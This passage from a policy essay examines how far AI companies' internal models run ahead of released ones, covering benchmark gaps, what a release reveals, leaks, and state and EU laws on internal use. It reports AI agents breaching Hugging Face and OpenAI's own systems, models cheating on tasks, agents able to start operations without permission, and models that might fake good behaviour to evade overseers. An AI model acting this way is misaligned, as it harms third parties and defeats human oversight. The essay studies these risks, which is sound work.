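The gap is always longer when counted from the end of the main training run than from first internal use, because a model fresh from that run can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. The difference has probably grown, since developers now do much more reinforcement learning after that run. Safety checks before internal use, such as the alignment evaluation that OpenAI required for Astra, can add to the difference because they lengthen only the gap counted from training. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic at first let staff use one of its internal models only where its controls were stronger.

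The start of internal use is the better point from which to measure the gap, because the company then begins to benefit from a model that nobody else has. If it is unknown when internal use began, measuring from a later event, such as a first demonstration, gives a minimum for the gap.

The gap between training and release is ambiguous for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that the model was trained nine to twelve months earlier, so between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released the model on June 20, two to five months later. But the company also released an improved version under the same name in October, and if Amodei meant that version, the gap was six to nine months.

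Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, the larger counterpart to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By mid-November 2024 it had removed mention of the model from its website, which a spokesperson called a marketing decision to show only available models. Amodei still planned to release it but would not give a date, according to a Bloomberg article quoted by Willison (2024). Bloomberg's sources said the model had improved less than its size and cost should have allowed. But in December the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the model had performed well and that Anthropic was using it to improve Sonnet. Amodei then denied that any larger model had played a part in training Sonnet. The two reports therefore disagree about whether Anthropic withheld a clearly better model or one that would have added little to what the public already had.

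### The documented gaps

The table lists the models with the best-documented dates. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to Claude Fable 5.1 before publishing its system card on September 1, 2026, so a testable version must have existed by about August 18. The model's knowledge runs to June 2026, which suggests that this version was at most three months old at release.

| Model | First known internal date | Public release | Calendar gap | Capability measure | Source |
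|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 14, 2023 | About 6 months | Top 10% on a simulated bar exam; GPT-3.5 was in the bottom 10% | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training in early 2024 | June 20, 2024 | 2 to 5 months from training | None for the gap | Amodei |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | By late 2024 | Never | Never closed | Disputed | Bloomberg, SemiAnalysis |
| o3 | Shown December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | At least 117 days | 75.7% on visual puzzles when shown, 53% when sold | ARC Prize Foundation |
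| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | Never; similar model on June 9 | 105 days to the similar model | Large jump over Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By July 15, 2026 | None known | At least 48 days by September 1 | 1.5 index points above Mythos 5 | Mowshowitz |
| GPT-6 Astra | By August 1, 2026 | September 4, 2026 | At least 34 days | None for the gap | OpenAI, Notebookcheck |
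| Claude Fable 5.1 | By about August 18, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | About 2 weeks to 3 months | 2.5 index points above Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's next-generation model | By September 8, 2026 | None identified | Unknown | "Significantly more capable" than Astra | Liberty |

Few of these gaps are exact. Astra's could be much longer than 34 days, because OpenAI has not published the date its researchers started using the model.

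### Model 2's small lead

Model 2 is the best-measured example of a model its developer has kept internal. Anthropic disclosed it in its risk report of August 14, 2026, which covers the period up to July 15. The report also describes Model 1, which is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

Press accounts say Model 2 scored 162.79 on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), compared with 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 158.91 for Mythos Preview. *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (凤凰网, 2026) credits these figures to a user of X. Mowshowitz, who worked through the 186-page report itself, also gives Model 2 a 1.5-point lead over Mythos 5.

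The AECI is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one number. It relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In its common form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

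The scale starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is set at 130 points. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, reached 161.98 a little over 26 months later, so Anthropic's models gained about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, Model 2's lead equals just over five weeks of progress. Mowshowitz also estimates the lead at about a month.

That lead of 1.5 points is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, which gives Mythos 5.1 a 95% range of 158.20 to 169.00. The difference between two models may be more certain than either score, since dropping a benchmark can move both in the same direction, but the lead could still easily reflect the choice of benchmarks.

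Anthropic also recalculates every score when it adds new results. Mythos 5's score fell by 1.83 points between August and September, although the model had not changed. Comparing an August score with a September one is therefore misleading. It is safer to compare each model with Mythos 5 in the same edition.

| Model | August score | September score | Lead over Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 159.46 | |
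| Model 2 | 162.79 | | 1.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 160.73 | 1.27 |
| Mythos 5.1 | | 161.98 | 2.52 |

Mythos 5.1 is about a point ahead of Model 2 when each is measured against Mythos 5, although its score is lower, at 161.98 to Model 2's 162.79. Ordinary customers could buy Mythos 5.1 as Fable 5.1 from September 1. So on this index, publicly available models had probably caught up with Model 2 within seven weeks of the risk report's cut-off date, except in the fields where Fable's safeguards apply. Opus 5, which Anthropic released on July 24, had already closed most of the gap.

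Model 2 looks stronger on CoBench, a test Anthropic built from its own engineering problems. Anthropic gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the real cause. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

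Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85% on this test. Model 2 closed a little over a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and 85%. 凤凰网 instead describes 85% as the success rate of Anthropic's human researchers.

CoBench has flaws too. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic left out the faults that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose, which lowers that model's score and exaggerates Model 2's lead over it. In September Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for such work. By then Anthropic had added more problems to the benchmark and warned against comparing the new scores directly with those from August. Fable 5.1 may therefore have matched Model 2 on general tests while remaining behind it at research engineering.

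Mowshowitz suspects that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes, because Anthropic compared its improvement with the huge jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's point was that Model 2's jump was smaller, and the comparison doesn't show by how much. Mowshowitz also suggests that Anthropic never gave Model 2 the full range of general skills because it was meant for internal work. This explanation fits both scores better, and it fits Anthropic's description of the model as one of many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

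When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on September 1, it said it still had no plans to release Model 1 or Model 2. 凤凰网 reported a joke on X that Anthropic would change its mind once OpenAI released Astra, but Astra came out on September 3 and Anthropic does not appear to have released either model since. With Fable 5.1 on sale, it had little commercial reason to. Competition seems to have given customers a model about as good as Model 2 for most purposes, without forcing the release of Model 2 itself.

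### What the figures miss

A table like the one above leaves out any model its developer has never mentioned. Before August 14, it would have had no row for Model 2, although Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily.

Recent gaps also look shorter than they are. Suppose a company starts using a new model internally every month, and releases half of its models after one month and half after eight. The average gap is 4.5 months. But among models from the past six months, every one released so far took one month, because those that take eight months have not been released yet. This may partly explain the short gaps of late 2026.

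Companies also choose what to disclose. Anthropic described Model 2 in a document about risk, where it had little to gain from making the model sound impressive. OpenAI had a strong reason to make its next-generation model sound impressive, because it mentioned the model while announcing a mathematical success. These two disclosures therefore don't show that OpenAI's internal models were further ahead of its released ones than Anthropic's were.

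Even an outside examiner may depend on the companies' consent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR agreed that any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its private information. The companies could also redact that information, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. The sample was good because all four were leading developers, but a company with an unusually large gap between its internal and released models could have left without anyone outside knowing why.

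A single score can also hide large differences between fields. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build working attacks, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Fable's safeguards block much of that work, so ordinary customers remain further behind in hacking than the AECI suggests. In research, Model 2's lead of 12.5 percentage points over Mythos 5 on CoBench looks more impressive than its lead on the general index.

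Finally, the tests are becoming too easy. On a benchmark with an invented value of 0.2 for a, a 1.5-point lead raises the expected score from 50% to 57% if the benchmark's difficulty matches the weaker model's ability. If the benchmark is 20 points easier, the same lead raises the score only from 98.2% to 98.7%, which is hard to distinguish from luck. This may be why the range for Mythos 5.1 extends 7 points above its score but less than 4 below. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Model 2's true lead could therefore be larger than 1.5 points.

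### Why staff reported a much larger gap

The lead of about five weeks was measured at one company in mid-July, two weeks after Fable 5 went back on sale. The capability gap is usually smallest soon after a release and grows when the next strong model becomes available internally. This timing may explain why the lead seems hard to reconcile with what employees told Axios in November, that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

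More than four months passed between the two accounts. At 1.2 points a month, Anthropic's internal models would have gained about 5 points in that time, and customers would have received much of that gain through Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The employees were therefore probably describing either a new jump or faster progress than before. OpenAI's mathematical results that autumn are some evidence of a jump, at least in mathematics.

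Employees may also mean something different by "powerful". A model that can run experiments for days without help may seem far stronger to a researcher than an index of mostly shorter tests would suggest. Those who spoke to Axios were worried about safety, so they may have been thinking of the most alarming abilities. The July measurement is not good evidence against their account, but their account includes no score showing how large the gap had become.

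Brinton's average gap of about 5 AECI points, or roughly four months of progress, is a better guide to 2026 as a whole than either. It covers late February to late September, and Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview for about half of that period. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its public index in 2026. That index is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, but the figures suggest that the gap inside Anthropic was substantial, though smaller than the one between closed and open models.

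### Whether the gaps have grown

Models that reach the public do not seem to be spending longer inside the lab before release. GPT-4 was released after about six months and o3 after at least four. Customers waited three and a half months for a model comparable to Mythos Preview, and probably no more than three for Fable 5.1. The delays appear to be getting shorter, but the sample is tiny and several of the recent figures are only minimums.

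The clearer change is that companies now openly describe strong models they don't plan to sell. Anthropic never properly explained what happened to Claude 3.5 Opus, but in 2026 it said it would keep Models 1 and 2 internal. This may be a change in candour more than in behaviour, since nobody knows how many such models existed earlier.

Faster progress has meanwhile widened the gap that each month of delay creates. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best scores on its index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If the same was true of Anthropic's scale, progress in GPT-4's time was about 0.6 points a month, half the 2026 pace of 1.2. At those rates, a six-month delay in GPT-4's time left the public a little under 4 points behind, and a delay of three and a half months in 2026 leaves it a little over 4 points behind. On this rough calculation, the gap stayed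 about the same even though the delay was shorter.

The calculation uses average rates, but both models were bigger jumps than average. The bar exam results show that people who had only GPT-3.5 in early 2023 were much further behind than the calculated 4 points. It is therefore hard to argue that the public was worse off in the summer of 2026 than in early 2023.

The outlook depends on whether progress is still accelerating. Anthropic argued in September that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump in capability that did not speed up later progress. But METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks. If METR is right and the same holds for general ability, a three-month delay now leaves the public almost twice as far behind as it used to. The capability gap may therefore have begun to widen in the second half of 2026, even though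 companies were releasing models as quickly as before.

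## What outsiders learn from a release and cannot learn without one

Any customer can test Claude Fable 5.1, but nearly everything the public knows about Anthropic's internal Model 2 comes from Anthropic. The fourth premise of the argument from competition is that releasing a model is enough to make its capabilities visible. This is mostly true of the version on sale. But a release reveals little about how a company uses its models internally, and people may need to know about a model's dangers before its developer releases it, or even if it never does.

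### What public access makes possible

Before a launch, outside testers depend on the company's goodwill. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model, and that they often share a single connection with a cap on its use. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side". After a release, a researcher can pay for access like anyone else and publish an unflattering result without asking permission. The company could close that researcher's account, but it can't easily do that to everyone.

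After a release, groups such as Epoch AI can run the same tests on every company's models. Others can repeat the experiments as long as the company keeps that version of the model available. Good tests are still hard to make. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would need serious, unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

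Many users will also run into faults that a few testers miss. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. A developer that tests the model in 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a million users with one conversation each will encounter it about ten times. They may not recognise it, though. Users soon noticed that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered them, but a subtly wrong answer about tax law could go unnoticed for much longer.

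Release also lets researchers study how a model affects people. In early 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and offered half of them ChatGPT, which cut the average time by 40% and improved the quality of the work. They could run this experiment because ChatGPT was open to the public. Outsiders find it harder to study how millions of people use a chatbot in ordinary life, because the company has the records. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional reliance on ChatGPT, partly through a four-week experiment on about 1,000 people, which outsiders could have run alone. They also used an automated analysis of nearly 40 million real conversations, which outsiders could not have done without OpenAI's records.

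Finally, a release lets outsiders compare a product with its developer's claims. OpenAI had claimed that o3 scored 25% on the FrontierMath test, when every model on sale scored below 2%. That figure stood for almost four months, until Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% two days after o3 went on sale. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) cites the discrepancy as a reason to examine companies' benchmark scores closely.

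Epoch AI's score for o3 corrected the impression that customers would get a model that scored 25%, but it did not show that OpenAI had lied. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch AI's.

OpenAI had access to most of the FrontierMath questions, but Epoch AI had held back 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI could use those 50 to check whether a model had an unfair advantage on the rest, but only roughly, because a score of 25% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

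A release also gives watchdogs a date for checking whether a company has kept its promises. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Checking the accusation required only OpenAI's own documents, but without a launch it would have been less clear that the assessments were due.

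### What a release leaves hidden

Customers see a model's answers, but companies usually withhold or summarise its reasoning. A correct answer alone doesn't always show whether the model solved the problem or took a shortcut that will fail next time.

Outsiders can't use the versions without safeguards that a company runs internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, gives the example of image generators, which can produce extremely realistic pictures of any scene when they have no safeguards. People who know this can be suspicious of pictures online, but people who have tried only the public version may not realise how good the fakes can be.

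In a more recent example, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refused fewer requests was taking part in the breach of Hugging Face two days after OpenAI put the model on general sale. Customers could not have seen this behavior in the version they used. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes its public safeguards when it trains and experiments with models. OpenAI has acknowledged doing so in this case, which was a test of the most its models could do. The two sides disagree about whether it took enough precautions.

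A release also doesn't show how a company divides its computing power between serving customers and running experiments. Outsiders can photograph a data centre from above and estimate its electricity use, but the building looks the same in either case. A company could move half of its chips from one use to the other, and outsiders would see a change in its products only if they became slower or scarcer.

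Customers may also be using a model distilled from a stronger one they have never heard of. Companies sometimes explain how their models are related. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI described its "mini" and "nano" models as smaller, faster variants of its flagship. But customers of a distilled model have no reliable way to find out about an unreleased original. For example, anyone could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, but using it did not reveal whether Anthropic had improved it with the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus.

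This matters much more to people estimating how quickly AI is speeding up AI research than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, because the speedup depends on the best internal models and the computing power they get.

### What is unknown about a model kept internal

Charnock and colleagues sort the information that developers should disclose about internal models into four categories. The table applies them to an unreleased model and shows how much a release would help.

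| Category | What outsiders don't know | What a release would add |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model scores, and where it is much stronger than the models on sale | A great deal, at least for the version on sale |
| Usage | What work it does, and how long it works without human direction | Very little |
| Safety mitigations | What limits the company places on its own use, and how it has tested them | Information about customers' safeguards only |
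| Governance | Who may use it and for what, and what has gone wrong | Very little |

How a company uses a model internally can matter as much as how capable the model is. A model that drafts marketing emails can do limited damage, but if a model generates training data for the next one, its mistakes could spread to every later product. Autonomy also matters, because a model that works for days without direction can do more before anyone intervenes than one that stops every few minutes.

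Outsiders also have a stake in who may use the model. If only a few executives can use a system far better than anything else available, they gain power that nobody outside can check. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that companies disclose roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. They also want companies to disclose recent incidents, such as a model cheating badly on its tasks, because weekly incidents would imply a very different level of risk from a single incident in a year of heavy use.

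They name four disclosures as priorities: how a company's internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, which worrying behaviours it looks for and how it would respond to them, and how many changes to the training of frontier models a human expert reviews. Only the first concerns the models' abilities. A customer could learn almost none of this by using the product.

Some companies volunteer such information, though it can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average, but concluded that the model had not dramatically sped up AI research. Both statements can be true if other steps hold the research back, but outsiders can't check either. Charnock and colleagues also warn that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, since it might then have to report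 what it found.

METR's essay explains why these gaps matter before any launch. Safety tests for cars and toys mostly protect the people who buy them, so it makes sense to do them just before sale. But before an AI model has any customers, thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals its developer never intended. METR compares AI models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which governments require people to secure long before they are used. It adds that training is harder to undo than a release, because a company can stop selling a model, but someone might steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

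The essay doesn't ask companies to announce every ability at once, and it accepts that secrecy gives some protection against theft. METR also still wants tests before release. But its argument limits what the fourth premise can establish. Even if a release made everything about a model visible, the public would learn of some dangers only after facing them for months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, went further after the Hugging Face breach, writing on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

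### METR's access to four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn without a release. For the report, which covers February 16 to March 16, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their best internal models. METR could read the models' full reasoning, and the companies gave it non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), companies also told it privately about incidents. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

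METR learned about usage and incidents that a public release would not have revealed. Each company decided which of its own non-public facts METR could include in its report, but none had the right to approve the report as a whole. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish. This time it gave the companies notice by sending them a draft a week before publication, and it made minor changes in response to their comments.

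Readers still have to trust METR about what is missing from its report. METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise, but it made that judgement itself. It also admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected the project's design. A researcher who tests a product on sale has less reason to worry about those relations.

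METR's report came out 64 days after the assessment period ended. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in the meantime, so some of what METR examined was probably no longer at the frontier. Because METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, readers learned about the general level of risk but not whose models were most capable. Customers can make that comparison themselves once models are released.

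Such access can still correct a developer's account. METR (2026) reviewed the conclusions about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public version along the lines anticipated in METR's revised review.

### How the public learned about the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face incident shows how the public can find out what an unreleased model has done when its developer has no plan to sell it. The breach took place from July 11 to 13, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), explaining that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack but that the company didn't know which model was responsible. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

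According to OpenAI's report, the company first noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face on July 20. OpenAI thus seems not to have known what its models had done when Hugging Face announced the breach. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, while the California Attorney General says OpenAI claimed to have learned of it only after Hugging Face informed the company. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. On any of these accounts, a rule requiring OpenAI to disclose what it knew would have produced no disclosure by July 16.

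On July 21 OpenAI admitted the models were its own. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it added that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which OpenAI published in September, identified an internal-only research model as the main driver of the breach.

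The public learned about this prototype because it harmed another company that could detect the attack and was willing to announce it. Competition for customers would not have exposed it. An incident with no outside victim is easier to miss. OpenAI's agents had also breached OpenAI's own systems, and that became public only in August, as part of the explanation of the Hugging Face case.

Even after OpenAI's admission, outsiders had little to go on. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) counted three useful documents on July 22: two statements from the companies involved and an academic paper about the test the models had been taking. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved. The two organisations took no payment, but their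 work did not cover the earlier incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. The public did not learn until August 26 that OpenAI had missed several warning signs before the breach, as Axios reported from the company's technical report in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

More cases then emerged, some through outsiders. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by advocates for whistleblowers, Koch (2026) accuses OpenAI of keeping at least one incident quiet for weeks until external investigators found it. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity by its models and published anonymised summaries. The first disclosure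 therefore led to many others, though it is unclear how many would have come out if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

A leak can reveal that a model exists before its developer announces it. On March 26, 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left descriptions of Claude Mythos in a data store that anyone could search. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for 30 days by then, and the official announcement was still 12 days away. The company confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers and called it "a step change".

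The leak gave the public some warning but little evidence. It consisted mainly of two versions of a draft blog post, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Readers therefore saw the company's own description of its product slightly early, but had to wait until April for a system card and an independent evaluation. Leaked publicity is also easy to mistake for a deliberate campaign, especially when it praises the product.

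Employees can reveal less flattering information but have trouble proving it. The people who told Axios in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had far more powerful internal models gave no scores. A warning that a model is dangerous can sound like more industry hype. Logs or examples of the model's work would be more convincing, but confidentiality agreements usually forbid employees from sharing them, and some would be dangerous to publish.

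Employees also risk their jobs. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator.

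OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. They replied that they did not believe their contact with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI had complained of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The public can't tell who is right, and since the researchers deny leaking anything, they may not be whistleblowers. But the firings could make other employees more cautious about even authorised contact with evaluators, and outside access depends on that contact.

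California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious AI risks, but late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across an alarming ability while training a model might not qualify.

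Leaks and whistleblowers may also become less common as companies automate their research. If a few senior researchers can use thousands of AI agents to run a project that would otherwise need hundreds of people, fewer people will know about it, and the company can more easily identify the source of a leak.

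## Rules that could secure visibility where competition does not

The public learns from leaks and whistleblowers only by chance. A law could require companies to report regularly on their internal models, whether or not they have rivals. Three American states and the European Union now have rules that cover internal use, but all of these rules require much more when a company releases a model.

### What the laws require

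California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

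A large developer must publish a report on a new frontier model only if it deploys the model, and must do so by the day of deployment. The report must include the model's intended uses and restrictions, summaries of the developer's risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must describe and justify what it removes.

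SB 53 also requires a company to follow its own framework. If the company promises in its framework to report publicly on internal models, the promise becomes a legal duty. The company can still drop the promise by publishing a new framework and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's wording closely. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A limited release like Project Glasswing would therefore count as deployment, but giving METR access for testing would not. Companies send their internal-use summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services,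 and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

New York also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it defines them narrowly. They include deaths and injuries from a loss of control, catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did far less than a billion dollars of damage, so it would probably have counted only if investigators had found such deception.

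Illinois's SB 315 goes further. It is the only one of the three state laws to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's framework requirements and can have no financial interest in the company, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The company must then post a redacted report on its website, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. As in California, large developers must also report to the state every three months on risks from internal use. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) names the agency that receives these reports.

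The EU's AI Act is supplemented by a voluntary Code of Practice. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act probably covers systems that companies put into service for their own use. But the Code requires a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. For a purely internal model, the main document is a general safety framework. Companies send these documents to regulators, and the Code calls for public summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks.

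| Rules | Duties for internal use | Added on release | Who receives internal-use reports | What the public sees about internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework, quarterly risk summaries | Public transparency report | Office of Emergency Services | Framework |
| New York | Framework, quarterly risk summaries | Public transparency report | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Framework |
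| Illinois | Framework, quarterly risk summaries, annual audits from 2028 | Public transparency report | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Framework, redacted audit report |
| European Union | General framework, reports of serious incidents | Detailed report to regulators | AI Office | Framework summary, where needed |

None of these rules requires a company to tell the public that a particular unreleased model exists. Under them, Anthropic would have had to report publicly on Model 2 only if it had promised to in its own framework.

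### What regulators could still miss

Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU rules in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, and found several gaps that could leave internal models without oversight.

One problem is scope. Neither state defines "extensively", so a company must decide whether a model that fifty researchers use all day is in extensive use. The EU exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow, but a company could try to claim it for a model that only does AI research.

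Internal models also change more continuously than products do. Customers want a stable version, but a company can retrain an internal model every week and connect it to new tools. Suppose a company sends California its summary on March 31 and gives the model permission to launch training runs on April 1. The state might not learn about the new permission until the end of June. The laws don't define which changes to an internal model would require an earlier update.

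Finally, regulators depend on what companies tell them. The two states receive summaries of risk assessments, not the test results behind them, and cannot independently verify the summaries. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where companies submit detailed plans before testing begins. They also point out that a regulator needs information to know which systems to investigate, but can often get that information only by investigating. Illinois's auditors should reduce this problem from 2028, but an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without telling the public how capable its internal models are.

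### Whether the laws would bind a dominant developer

The state laws apply based on a company's size and the computing power it uses, so a company can't escape them by defeating its rivals, as it could escape competitive pressure. But the laws would cover only some of the dominant developers described earlier.

New York's definition of a large developer requires more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars, but investment isn't revenue, and the company has nothing to sell. It would probably not have to publish a framework or report on internal use, even though outsiders have no products from which to learn about its models. New York's law also covers only nongovernmental developers, so it leaves out a national AI project run by the government. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company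 that learned to train an equally strong model with fewer operations could fall below the threshold.

The penalties are also small. New York caps them at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A fine that size would barely affect a company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, though the publicity might matter more.

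### When a rule delays only the release

A rule that applies only on release can leave the public further behind. Suppose a law requires two months of tests before a model goes on sale, but nothing before staff use it. If a company's models improve by two points a month, the law adds four points to the capability gap.

The AI Futures Project warned about this effect in *Beware delaying public deployment*. It wants a small gap mainly because the greatest danger may arise before release. An internal model with harmful goals could pass them on to the stronger model it helps to build. By the time the company tests it for release, the stronger model may be able to fake good behaviour or outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it. The essay also argues that a small gap gives society more chance to react to new capabilities, spreads power more widely, and gives outside safety researchers better models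 to study and use in their work.

The essay lists rules that could delay release, including SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and proposals to make AI companies liable for serious harm. California's SB 53 probably has little effect, because a company needs no official approval to release a model and can meet the reporting duty with a system card, which the leading companies already publish. The long delays of 2026 resulted instead from Anthropic's own decision about Mythos and the US government's intervention. Liability could have a larger effect, because a company would fear lawsuits from customers but might expect few over a model it used only internally.

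The case for early release is weaker where a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. The essay concedes that delay probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term, but describes the effect over one to five years as unclear. It also grants that the best protection might be to keep the public version permanently behind the internal one, so that defenders always had better AI than attackers, but says this would be expensive and hard to sustain.

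Faster AI research is "plausibly the biggest downside" of release, according to the essay. Release helps competitors, so dangerous models would arrive sooner and the leader would have less time to be careful. The AI Futures Project guesses that the benefits still outweigh this, but it is not confident. It accepts that delaying release could be a useful first step towards delaying internal use too.

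### The proposals of late 2026

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations such as METR who have continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

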